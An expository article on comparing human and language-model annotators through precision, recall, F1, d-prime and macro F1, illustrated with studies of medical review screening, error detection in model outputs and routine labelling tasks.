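The person and the model are about equally good at recognising relevant documents, but the person's threshold is one standard deviation higher. If the person used the model's threshold, the theory predicts that they would find about 107 relevant documents with 76 false alarms, almost the same as the model's 108 and 72. With 120 relevant documents, the remaining difference in d-prime could easily be due to chance.

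This way of scoring document searches is older than F1. Van Rijsbergen recounts that Swets proposed it in 1963 because he wanted a measure that didn't depend on how readily a system returned documents. Swets used it to evaluate about fifty retrieval methods in 1967, but it never became popular in that field. Van Rijsbergen objected, among other things, that nobody had shown that the evidence follows bell curves.

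The assumption of equal spread also matters. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small language models on factual questions, using the probability a model gave its answer as the evidence that the answer was correct. This evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. The ratio of the smaller spread to the larger was between 0.52 and 0.84, compared with about 0.80 in studies of human memory.

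Unequal spreads could overturn the conclusion that the person and the model are equally skilled. With equal spreads, a person who flagged irrelevant documents as often as the model does would find 89% of the relevant ones, close to the model's 90%. If the ratio of the spreads were 0.6, the same person would find only about 80%. Researchers can't tell which ratio is right from one pair of recall and false-alarm rates, so they need results at several thresholds before they can say much about skill.

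Models with opposite thresholds can get nearly equal scores on real benchmarks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that had to decide when a request called for using a software tool. Their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, was 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most requests, including many that didn't need it. The first model needed to use the tool more often and the second less often, but balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so it isn't comparable across benchmarks.

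### Moving a model along its curve

A person who labels documents "relevant" or "not relevant" produces one pair of precision and recall values, called an operating point. To get another, people must label the documents again with different instructions. If a model gives each document a score, researchers can get a whole curve of operating points from one set of scores by changing the threshold.

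Changing the prompt also moves the operating point. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested whether 13 models refused unsafe requests without refusing safe ones. It used eight types of system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request. All 13 models refused more readily with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering. Average c fell from 0.55 with the answering prompts to 0.30 with the refusing prompts. For a model with a d-prime of 2.4, this drop would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The prompts had much less effect on d-prime, whose average ranged from 2.25 to 2.46 across the prompt types that differed most clearly.

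Telling the model the prevalence is a less dependable method. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and told them either 20% or 80% of the texts were by AI. The higher figure made models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly every text the same answer whichever figure they saw. After assistant training, five of the six models overreacted, shifting 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as an ideal reasoner would. The order of the answer options also moved the criterion. Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so published precision and recall figures may not hold for the same model with a different prompt.

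Cacioli found that raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, changed both the threshold and the measured ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so it did not adjust the threshold alone. Raising the temperature also changes the answers themselves. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0.

### Comparing a person's point with a model's curve

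When a model has a curve, researchers can compare it with a person by adjusting its threshold until its recall or false-alarm rate matches the person's, then comparing the other measure. If the equal-spread assumptions hold in the document example, the model would find about 75 relevant documents at the person's false-alarm rate, while the person found 72. At the person's recall, it would raise about 7 false alarms, while the person raised 8. The model's curve passes almost through the person's point, so there is little evidence that either is better. With a real model, researchers can calculate these figures directly from its scores without assuming bell curves.

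Comparing the person's F1 with the model's highest possible F1 would be unfair. A developer could raise the model's F1 from 0.72 to about 0.78 by choosing a threshold at which it finds 93 relevant documents and raises 24 false alarms. The model would then appear to beat the person by 6 points, but nobody asked the person to aim for a high F1, and they could reach about 0.77 with a similar threshold. Tuning the threshold on the test items would inflate the model's score further. The developers of the satellite system avoided this by choosing their threshold, 0.935, on separate development data before applying it to a sealed test set.

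Averaging several people's recall and false-alarm rates can make them look less skilled than they are. Suppose one person has the 60% recall and 0.9% false-alarm rate of the example, and an equally skilled colleague with a lower threshold has 89% and 8.6%. Their averages are 75% and 4.8%, but at a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, either of them would find about 83% of the relevant documents. The average recall is 8 points too low because both people's results lie on the same upward-bulging curve of recall against false-alarm rate, and the midpoint of a straight line between two points on that curve lies below it.

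Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, argue that this mistake biases medical comparisons in favour of AI, and cite a review that found such averages in at least 70% of studies comparing doctors with models. They recommend fitting a summary curve through the doctors' individual points, as medical researchers do when combining studies of a diagnostic test. They then compare the area under this curve with the area under the model's curve. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen negative one.

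In a well-known study of skin cancer, the average of 22 dermatologists fell below the model's curve. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a summary curve to the dermatologists' results, the area under it was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the model, so the dermatologists appeared better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to estimate those results by eye from a published graph, and the area includes thresholds that the dermatologists may never use. Even so, the re-analysis shows that averaging alone could have made the model appear better.

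Their re-analysis of CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, was less decisive. The area was 0.77 for the model and 0.73 for four radiologists, but the radiologists' confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.83. So they doubt the original finding that the model's F1 was significantly higher.

Researchers can also get a curve from one person by asking for a rating, such as 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no. Treating only 5s as flags gives one operating point, treating 4s and 5s as flags gives another, and so on. But people may judge differently on an unfamiliar scale. Radiologists, for example, report whether a lung nodule is present and don't normally score it out of 100. If the real job requires a yes or no, it is probably better to collect that answer first and then ask how confident the person is.

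### Averaging F1 over classes

When a task has more than two categories, or two that both matter, researchers often calculate precision, recall and F1 for each category and report an average called macro F1. Macro F1 can hide opposite errors, just as a single F1 can.

Suppose an annotator sorts 60 articles about politics and 40 about business. They mislabel 24 politics articles as business and 4 business articles as politics, leaving 36 correct in each category. Precision is 0.90 and recall is 0.60 for politics, while precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.90 for business. Both categories have an F1 of 0.72, so macro F1 is also 0.72, which doesn't show that the annotator overuses the business label. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that macro F1 doesn't depend on how each category's errors divide between false positives and false negatives.

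A second formula, also called macro F1, averages precision and recall over the categories first, then combines the two averages. For these articles, both averages are 0.75, so this version gives 0.75 instead of 0.72. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank systems differently. Scores for people and a model are therefore comparable only if they use the same version, which readers can't check if a paper reports "macro F1" without the formula.

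Macro F1 gives every category equal weight, so a category with 10 items counts as much as one with 500. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all categories before calculating the score, so common categories dominate. When each item gets exactly one label and the score includes every category, micro F1 equals accuracy.

Subtracting recall from precision for each category is a simple way to find what these averages hide. A positive difference means the annotator uses a label too rarely, and a negative one means they use it too often. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026), a language model labelling reports of political violence had precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.46 for government attacks on civilians, so it missed more than half of them.

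### When one number is enough

If researchers know how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, the best single number is a weighted total of the two. When each miss counts as five false alarms, that total is 248 for the person and 132 for the model in the original 1,000 documents. If the job has a minimum acceptable recall, researchers can choose between annotators who can reach it by comparing their precision at that recall. The area under the curve is useful when nobody has chosen a threshold, although a model with a larger area can be worse at the threshold the job needs.

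F1 works well as a quick ranking when one annotator has both higher precision and higher recall, because F-beta then favours that annotator for any value of β. It also suits searches where both kinds of error matter about equally and the number of irrelevant documents correctly ignored is unimportant. Christen and colleagues contrast this with cancer testing, where correctly clearing healthy people matters but F1 does not count it.

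## Studies that compare the precision and recall of people and models

Most studies that compare people with models report a single score for each. Those that report precision and recall separately mainly cover medical literature reviews, the detection of errors in model-written text, and routine labelling. In several of them, a reader who saw only F1 or accuracy would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

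### Screening abstracts for medical reviews

A systematic review gathers every study that meets stated criteria on a medical question. Reviewers first read the titles and abstracts of their search results, often thousands of them, to decide which articles to read in full.

Sanghera and colleagues tested people and models on this step using all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of such reviews. They repeated each review's database search and treated the studies in the final review as the correct inclusions. Their comparison set has 800 records, made up of the 271 eligible records and 23 ineligible records from each review. Three researchers screened these records using the reviews' criteria. Six models did the same with six prompts. One prompt showed only the title, and the other five ranged from neutral to an "extreme" lean towards including articles.

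Sanghera and colleagues report that models beat people on both measures, with a best recall of 1.000 against 0.775 and a best precision of 0.927 against 0.911. The full results, with counts that follow from the published rates, are less one-sided:

| Screener | Lean towards inclusion | Found, of 271 | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (person) | None | 202 | 20 | 0.745 | 0.910 | 0.819 |
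| Bravo (person) | None | 195 | 19 | 0.720 | 0.911 | 0.804 |
| Charlie (person) | None | 210 | 24 | 0.775 | 0.897 | 0.832 |
| GPT-3.5 | Heavy | 271 | 321 | 1.000 | 0.458 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4 | Extreme | 164 | 13 | 0.605 | 0.927 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4o | Extreme | 247 | 55 | 0.911 | 0.818 | 0.862 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Heavy | 206 | 30 | 0.760 | 0.873 | 0.813 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 236 | 172 | 0.871 | 0.578 | 0.695 |
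| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 222 | 18 | 0.819 | 0.925 | 0.869 |

GPT-3.5 found every eligible study, but it flagged 592 of the 800 records, and more than half of those flags were wrong. GPT-4 had the highest precision but found fewer eligible studies than any of the three people. Both models had a lower F1 than all three people.

The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are better evidence that a model can outperform these people. Claude had higher precision and higher recall than each of them, so it ranks first however the two measures are weighted. Its prompt was also neutral, like the people's instructions. But its lead was modest, with 12 more eligible studies found and 6 fewer false alarms than Charlie, the person with the highest recall.

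GPT-4o's advantage is harder to interpret, because it was prompted to lean strongly towards inclusion and the people were not. D-prime, which measures skill after adjusting for willingness to flag studies, is about 2.6 for GPT-4o, 2.7 for Claude and 2.4 to 2.5 for the people. If the equal-spread assumptions hold, GPT-4o would find about 82% of the eligible studies at Charlie's false-alarm rate, compared with the 91% it actually found and the 77.5% Charlie found.

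Claude and GPT-4o have nearly the same F1, but GPT-4o found 25 more eligible studies and raised 37 more false alarms. It is therefore the better screener for this set if a missed study is worse than 1.5 false alarms. GPT-3.5 has the lowest F1, although it was the only screener that missed no eligible studies. The published balanced accuracy for GPT-4 is also misleading, because it doesn't match the average of recall and specificity that defines the metric. The published figure is 0.857, which would put GPT-4 level with the three people, but its published recall and specificity average only 0.790, which is lower than the score of any of them.

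### Choosing the best of many prompts

Sanghera and colleagues picked each model's prompt using the same 800 records on which they compared the model with people. For most models, they took the prompt with the highest balanced accuracy. This inflates the model's score, because the highest score is usually partly due to chance.

If several prompts are equally good and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected inflation is:

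inflation = m × s

Here s is the standard error, the typical gap between a score on a sample of this size and the true value. The multiplier m depends on the number of options compared, and is 1.27 for 6 prompts and 2.12 for all 36 combinations of model and prompt. A screener with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 points on these records. Choosing the best of the 6 prompts would therefore add about 1.7 points to its balanced accuracy, and choosing the best of the 36 combinations would add about 2.8.

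GPT-4o, the best of the 36, led the best person by 3.9 points. Luck probably explains less of this lead than the calculation suggests, because a model makes many of the same mistakes whatever the prompt, and some prompts really are better than others. Charlie's score is also higher because it is the best of three.

GPT-3.5's perfect recall has the same weakness. Sanghera and colleagues chose the model's prompt because it found all 271 eligible studies, even though other prompts had higher balanced accuracy. A prompt with a true recall of 99.5% would find all 271 about a quarter of the time.

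The usual fix is to choose the prompt on one set of records and report its score on another. Sanghera and colleagues then ran five of the models, with their chosen prompts, on all 119,695 records from the searches, but the eligible records were the same 271 used to choose the prompts. The full run therefore tested only the models' false alarms on new records. Recall stayed between 0.756 and 1.000, as it was almost certain to do with the same eligible records. Testing recall on new eligible records would require a different set of reviews.

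### What happened on the full search results

About a third of the 800 records were eligible, compared with 1 in 440 in the full set. On the full set, the models' precision fell to between 0.004 and 0.096, so they wrongly flagged about 9 to 250 records for each eligible study they found.

Nobody screened the full set by hand for comparison. One person would need about 1,000 hours at two abstracts a minute, the maximum rate that Sanghera and colleagues cite for people using current screening tools. People's precision would also have been lower on the full set. They wrongly flagged 3.6% to 4.5% of ineligible records in the smaller set, and at those rates their precision on the full set would be about 0.04, well inside the models' range. The models' 0.096 is not comparable with the people's earlier 0.911 because eligible records were rarer in the full set.

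At least one model did better than expected from its earlier results. A precision of 0.096 implies that it wrongly flagged about 2% of ineligible records, while the lowest rate among these five models on the smaller set was 3.4%. The sampling may explain this. The smaller set included 23 ineligible records from every review, whether its search had returned 189 records or 20,319, and very large searches probably contain more articles that are obviously off-topic. People would also have found those easy to reject.

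Sanghera and colleagues used the reviews' original authors in place of new human screeners. These authors have 100% recall by construction, because their decisions make up the answer key. If they overlooked an eligible study, a model that finds it is marked as having made a false positive. Sanghera and colleagues acknowledge this problem and consider the three independent researchers the more useful comparison.

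The three researchers may be a weak baseline, however. Sanghera and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which single screeners found 87% of relevant studies and pairs found 97%, while the three researchers found only 72% to 77.5%. They weren't specialists in the 23 topics, and some of the reviews may have had poorly described criteria, since people and models tended to struggle on the same ones. The earlier trial used different articles, so its figures aren't directly comparable, but Claude's 82% is also below the 87% for single screeners in that trial.

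Cochrane-style reviews normally use at least two screeners, so the study also tested pairs. When an article was included if either member flagged it, 66 pairs had perfect recall. All 66 contained at least one model, and the highest precision among them was 0.458. GPT-3.5 has the same precision alone, so a partner added nothing to the best of these pairs. Requiring both members to agree seems more promising. GPT-3.5 and Claude found 270 of the 271 studies this way, though this pair too is one of the best of many combinations tested on the same records.

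### A larger lead in recall

Otto-SR is a workflow that uses language models to screen articles, extract their data and assess their risk of bias. The revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, whose lead author is Christian Cao, compares it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 citations from five reviews. The answer key is the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full articles. Otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for the researchers.

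The abstract doesn't give precision, but it is possible to work out what the rates would mean for a typical search. Suppose 100 of 10,000 citations are eligible:

| | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82 | 18 | 188 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 97.94% |
| Otto-SR | 97 | 3 | 208 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 97.89% |

The people have slightly higher accuracy than otto-SR, although they miss six times as many eligible studies. This would happen whenever fewer than about 1.3% of the citations were eligible. otto-SR's F1 score is only 4 points higher than the people's, even though its recall is 15 points higher, because both wrongly include many citations.

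Otto-SR has slightly lower specificity than the people but slightly higher precision. Its precision would be higher at any prevalence, because the share of eligible citations it flags is 46 times the share of ineligible citations it flags, compared with 43 times for the people. A greater willingness to flag citations can't explain its advantage, since otto-SR and the people flagged almost the same share of ineligible ones. D-prime is about 3.9 for otto-SR and 3.0 for the people. These results are stronger evidence of better screening than anything in the 800-record comparison.

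It is less clear whether the human recall of 81.7% is for one person or for two working together. The revised abstract refers to graduate-level researchers and claims only "high performance" for otto-SR. In a conference abstract from May 2026, Cao describes the same numbers as the result of "traditional dual human workflows" and calls otto-SR's performance "superhuman". A recall of 81.7% would be very low for two people, compared with the 97% for pairs in the earlier trial. If the figure is for one person, the comparison leaves out the second screener that a good review would have.

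Otto-SR also repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors found 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews, but any that the original authors overlooked would confirm that an answer key based on their decisions understates a model's precision. According to the UBC Wiki, Otto-SR uses GPT-4.1 for screening, and its developers have not released it as of 2026, so other teams can't easily repeat the test on new reviews.

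### Models that miss other models' errors

In early results, people were much better than models at finding mistakes in a model's answers. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a set of 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 to three kinds of task: writing maths problems to given requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question had an answer. Fourteen academics and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the answers, and a second person verified each label.

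The models tested are now historical, but their results are a striking example of what F1 can do. These are the figures for GPT-4's answers to the claim-checking task, 62.9% of which contained an error:

| Error detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 100.0% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 95.0% | 11.9% | 20.8% |
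| Claude 3 Opus | 78.2% | 38.6% | 48.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.4% | 83.2% | 69.9% |
| Random flags on 62.9% of answers | 62.9% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| A flag on every answer | 62.9% | 100.0% | 77.2% |

Llama 2 has the highest F1 of the 12 models on this task, and the older GPT-4 has the lowest, far below random guessing. Yet the answers that Llama 2 flagged were no more likely to contain an error than answers picked at random, while every answer that GPT-4 flagged contained one. Flagging every answer would have scored higher than all 12 models, because frequent flagging raises F1 when most answers contain errors. A developer who wants a short list of definite errors would prefer GPT-4, but none of the 12 models can be relied on to catch most errors.

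Across the benchmark, models with better general ratings had higher precision and lower recall. Kamoi and colleagues averaged each model's results over four prompts, which avoids choosing the prompt that happened to score best. Listing "error" before "no error" in the answer options raised average recall by 16 or 27 points, depending on the wording, though it made little difference to the strongest models. Taking a majority vote over several answers or several models didn't improve detection.

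The human scores are uncertain because people judged only 35 answers in each of six settings. When GPT-4 had written the answers, about 22 of the 35 contained an error. People's lowest recall, 81.8%, corresponds to finding 18 of 22 errors, so finding one more or one fewer would change it by 4.5 points. They had also practised the task, while the models got no examples. Even so, missing 4 of 22 errors is clearly better than missing nine in ten.

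### Newer models and faults in conversation

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) tested how well more recent models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, find faults in 600 chatbot conversations. The conversations were in six languages, and a model played the user. Ten annotators recorded whether each conversation contained any of eight faults, such as false statements, repetition or a lack of empathy.

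The models' accuracy was generally high, often above 85%, but this means little because most conversations don't have any given fault. The models also recognised conversations without a given fault about as well as people did. However, when Mendonça and colleagues calculated F1 for the faults themselves, both sets of human annotations significantly outperformed the best model on every fault except unintelligible replies. Even the top models scored below 0.4 for lack of empathy and lack of common sense. The main reason was low recall. Models that reasoned before answering usually missed fewer faults than those that didn't, though reasoning made little difference for OpenAI's models.

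The selection of conversations probably favoured GPT-4.1. Mendonça and colleagues first had it label about 36,000 conversations, then used its labels to pick a balanced set for people to annotate. GPT-4.1 later had the highest overall recall of the models tested. Selecting conversations this way can inflate a model's recall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are faulty, and a model flags 50 of the faulty ones and 50 of the others. Its recall is 50%. If researchers build a test from all 100 flagged conversations and a random 100 of the rest, the test will contain about 56 faulty conversations. The model has already flagged 50 of those, so its recall on the test will be about 90%.

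Mendonça and colleagues recognise this bias. Because the bias favoured GPT-4.1, the evidence that the model had lower recall than people is more convincing.

### High recall from marking too much

GPT-4o shows the opposite tendency in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025). The task was to mark any unsupported or misleading words in short, model-written descriptions of hotels. Schmidtová and colleagues hired 124 crowdworkers, had two of them mark each of 496 descriptions, and scored the two resulting sets of annotations against each other. The results below are for hotels with shorter source texts and count any overlap between two marked passages as a match.

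| Answer key | Scored against it | Passages marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | Group A | 144 | 0.280 | 0.288 | 0.284 |
| Group B | GPT-4o | 298 | 0.210 | 0.464 | 0.289 |
| Group A | Group B | 161 | 0.288 | 0.280 | 0.284 |
| Group A | GPT-4o | 298 | 0.198 | 0.425 | 0.270 |

GPT-4o and the people had almost the same F1, and which scored higher depended on which group supplied the answer key. GPT-4o marked about twice as many passages as the people did, which gave it much higher recall and lower precision. Schmidtová and colleagues found that it often gave nonsensical reasons for its marks.

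The human precision and recall swap when the other group's annotations are used as the answer key, because one group's false alarms are the other group's misses. The figures therefore show which group marked more errors, but not whether people tend to miss errors or mark ones that aren't there. The human scores in *MEDAL* have the same limitation because they also come from comparing annotators with one another.

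Only 24% of the crowdworkers in this study passed the attention checks, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing. Experts from the hotel company reviewed 60 of the passages that people had marked as errors and found no error in 32. GPT-4o's recall of 0.464 therefore partly measures how often it repeated people's mistakes or overlapped with them by chance. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that none of the models matched the human baseline. But when the type of error also had to match, GPT-4o had a higher F1 than group B on the shorter texts (0.147 against 0.106). Neither result is strong evidence about whether people or models are better at finding errors, because the human annotations used as the answer key were so unreliable.

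### Routine labels with high precision and low recall

Gao, Monroe and colleagues (*WhoSaidIt*, 2026) studied a labelling task at the language-learning company Duolingo, which matches sentences to the characters who speak them in its app. Annotators read a short text and decide whether it implies, for example, that the speaker is a parent, elderly or vegetarian. Language experts had labelled about 195,000 texts over a long period, using brief definitions. Gao and colleagues then wrote much more detailed guidelines and had one trained annotator per language relabel up to 3,000 of the texts, with a senior expert checking some of the results.

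The original labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes when scored against the new labels. Their recall was often around 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for male and female speakers. These figures suggest that people were nearly always right when they applied a label, but often missed about half the texts that deserved one. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 give an F1 of 0.64, which on its own could suggest generally careless work.

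People's true recall was probably higher than the measured figure, because Gao and colleagues chose about twice as many texts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disagreed with the original labels as texts on which it had agreed. For example, if people correctly label 80% of the texts that deserve a label, and a model independently finds 90% of them, then sampling two disagreements for every agreement among those texts would reduce people's measured recall to 53%. Selecting disagreements should also lower measured precision, because it includes more of the labels that people applied wrongly. Precision stayed high anyway, so that finding is more trustworthy than the one on recall.

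Some of the apparent omissions also result from changes in the rules. The new guidelines extended "adult" to speakers who mention professional, financial or civic responsibilities, and the original annotators couldn't have known this.

The published figures also conflict. Reported precision is above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, and reported recall is above 0.8 for both male and female. At least one of these two attributes must therefore exceed both thresholds, which would put its kappa between old and new labels above 0.8. But Gao and colleagues report kappas of 0.23 for male and 0.17 for female, so the precision and recall figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

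The experiment also shows how much detailed guidelines help models. At recognising meat-eaters, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 85.7% with detailed guidelines and 51.7% with only a brief definition and one example, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83.0% to 24.0%. The original annotators had also worked from brief definitions, so their performance is more comparable with the models' scores under short instructions. With those instructions, GPT-4.1's F1 ranged from 38.7% to 73.2% across the nine attributes, which includes the rough human figure of 64%.

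### A human score with no human test-takers

*LLMs as Data Annotators* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti, 2025) compares models with "human-level" performance at labelling names, skills and other entities in text. The human rows in its results are scores for RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, after it was trained on labels written by people. Ul Haq and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on labels written by a larger model, and scored both versions on the same test set. The results show how useful each set of labels is for training, so the human rows are not a baseline for how well people would do on the test.

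They are still informative about the kinds of mistakes in the labels. WNUT-17 is a dataset of rare and newly coined names.

| Dataset and source of training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT-17, people | 65.2% | 47.5% | 54.9% |
| WNUT-17, Qwen2.5-72B | 48.4% | 55.5% | 51.6% |
| Job skills, people | 54.3% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Job skills, GPT-4o mini | 21.4% | 52.9% | 30.4% |

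On WNUT-17, training on the larger model's labels instead of human labels raised recall by 8 points and lowered precision by 17, but changed F1 by only about 3 points. For soft skills in job adverts, recall was almost the same and precision fell by more than half. The larger models seem to have labelled many phrases that people would not have. The comparison probably favours the human labels somewhat, because people also labelled the test set, presumably following the same conventions.

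### Which patterns recur

People were usually cautious, in that they were more likely to miss an item than to flag one wrongly. Screeners in both medical studies missed around a fifth or more of the eligible articles but wrongly flagged less than 5% of the others. Duolingo's annotators and the single annotators in Natural Questions also had higher precision than recall. This is probably because a brief lapse of attention is enough to miss something, whereas people who flag a text wrongly have to misjudge it while looking at it closely. The main exception is the hotel crowdworkers. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the hotel's description.

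Models have no shared tendency of this kind, but an individual model can be consistent across studies. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 had high precision and low recall in both the screening study and ReaLMistake, even when prompted to lean heavily towards inclusion.

How a model's recall compares with people's also depends on the task. otto-SR, which uses GPT-4.1 for screening, missed far fewer articles than people did, but in *MEDAL* GPT-4.1 missed more faults than people did. The reason may be that reviews have written inclusion criteria that a model can check one by one, while a lack of empathy often has no obvious sign in the text. This is only a plausible guess, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

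The effect of a prompt can be hard to predict. In the screening study, models included more articles when the prompt encouraged inclusion more strongly. But when Schmidtová and colleagues asked models to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct description, the models marked more errors. Anyone who adjusts a prompt to change a model's precision or recall therefore has to measure both again.

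The answer key can determine whether people or models appear to miss more cases. Before the relabelling at Duolingo, Gao and colleagues scored a model against the original human labels. For texts with a child speaker, the model had a precision of 95.4% and a recall of 30.2%, so it seemed to be the one missing cases. When the new labels served as the answer key, people seemed to miss more. The two tests used different selections of texts and different rules for applying the labels.

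It is also unclear how much people could raise their low recall if asked. In the screening study, models had several chances to find a good balance between precision and recall, while each person worked under one neutral set of instructions. Sanghera and colleagues could test this by giving the same three researchers the "extreme" instructions and 800 records from a new set of reviews. At two abstracts a minute, each researcher would finish in less than seven hours.

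## When annotators disagree or the answer key is wrong

A low human score usually has one of four causes: careless work, a hard task, questions with several defensible answers, or a wrong answer key. The cause affects what a model's lead over people means. A lead over careless annotators might disappear if more careful people did the task, and a lead on a faulty key may only mean that the model gave the same wrong answers as the key.

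| Cause | What the results look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless work | People miss easy items as well as difficult ones | Have similar people redo a sample under supervision: they score much higher |
| Hard task | Mistakes cluster on items that need special knowledge | Give the items to specialists: they agree with each other and with the key |
| Several defensible answers | Careful people disagree | Give the items to specialists: they still disagree, and accept each other's reasons |
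| Wrong answer key | Careful people agree with each other but not with the key | Have people who haven't seen the key check disputed items against the source |

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, may have found careless work. Professional annotators marked the errors in a set of translations, and different annotators then repeated the job. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, the two rounds agreed no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more with one round than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in the round it matched less. However, the model and the annotators it agreed with may miss the same errors. A third group could redo a sample to settle which round is more reliable.

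Chervyakov and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 0.13 out of 1 on a set of university-level science questions, a good example of a hard task. These questions presumably have settled answers, so scientists should do far better. Supervising the crowdworkers more closely would not help much.

To study questions with several defensible answers, Declerck and colleagues asked 25 participants at a language technology conference in Copenhagen whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, using six items from WiC. On "line" in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", 11 people said yes and 14 said no. Over all six items, people matched the answer key 52% of the time. Three of the items also appear in the paper's list of problematic ones, so this figure isn't an estimate for WiC as a whole. Showing people the dictionary definitions behind the key would be a useful further check. If they then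 agreed, the task had lacked a rule for deciding, and the question didn't have several defensible answers.

MultiRC, a SuperGLUE reading task, has errors in its answer key. One passage reports that an art collector died at 81. The key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" and "80" as incorrect, so a careful reader gets two of the four right. Researchers can find such errors just by looking for equivalent answers with different labels. Someone who gives equivalent answers the same label gets exactly one of each contradictory pair right, so if 10% of the answers belong to such pairs, that person can't score above 95%.

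Several causes can lower the same score. People scored 81.8 on MultiRC, and Declerck and colleagues suggest faulty items and possibly low pay as reasons the score wasn't higher, though the actual pay is unknown. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Agreement helps to separate the causes, but it can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators each gave Danish benchmark items one of two labels. All three agreed on 84% of the items, and pairs agreed on 89%, yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.25. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 85% agreement between pairs, which would happen if 92% of the labels were the same. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.88. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements,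 which would show that these annotators rarely disagreed.

### HUME's three annotators and 16 datasets

El Assadi and colleagues created HUME to provide human baselines for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning. They took small samples from 16 datasets in MTEB, a standard benchmark for these models. People sorted texts into categories, grouped them by topic, ranked documents by relevance and rated how similar two texts were. Counting each language separately, there were 26 tasks across English, Arabic, Russian, Danish and Norwegian.

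People averaged 77.6% and ranked fourth overall, while the best of 13 embedding models averaged 80.1%. People beat every model on four tasks, none of them in English. The averages mix four metrics, including accuracy and correlation, so the 2.5-point gap is hard to interpret.

The human scores in El Assadi and colleagues' paper came from three of its authors, all men aged 20 to 35 with experience in language technology. Two of them labelled each English task and one labelled each task in another language, so the team could measure agreement only in English. A broader group might read emotion or offence differently, which could change both the human scores and the agreement.

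These are the results for eight of the English tasks, from lowest agreement to highest. The order is approximate because the agreement measures differ.

| Task | Agreement | People | Best model | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping arXiv papers | −0.001 (adjusted Rand index) | 49.2 | 84.6 | 35.4 |
| Grouping Reddit posts | 0.34 (adjusted Rand index) | 68.8 | 100.0 | 31.2 |
| Naming emotions | 0.39 (kappa) | 45.8 | 75.4 | 29.6 |
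| Sentiment of tweets | 0.48 (kappa) | 84.4 | 90.9 | 6.5 |
| Toxic comments | 0.55 (kappa) | 73.3 | 86.7 | 13.4 |
| Ranking documents (Robust04) | 0.72 (correlation) | 88.5 | 98.8 | 10.3 |
| Similarity of sentences (STS12) | 0.77 (correlation) | 91.2 | 92.0 | 0.8 |
| Grouping texts about cities | 0.91 (adjusted Rand index) | 97.6 | 100.0 | 2.4 |

In the emotion task, annotators chose one of six emotions for each social media post. One post, "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous", fits no single emotion well. El Assadi and colleagues compare the human score of 45.8% on this task with the best model's average of 87.1% over four English classification tasks. On the emotion task alone, that model scored 75.4%, and seven of the 13 models did worse than people.

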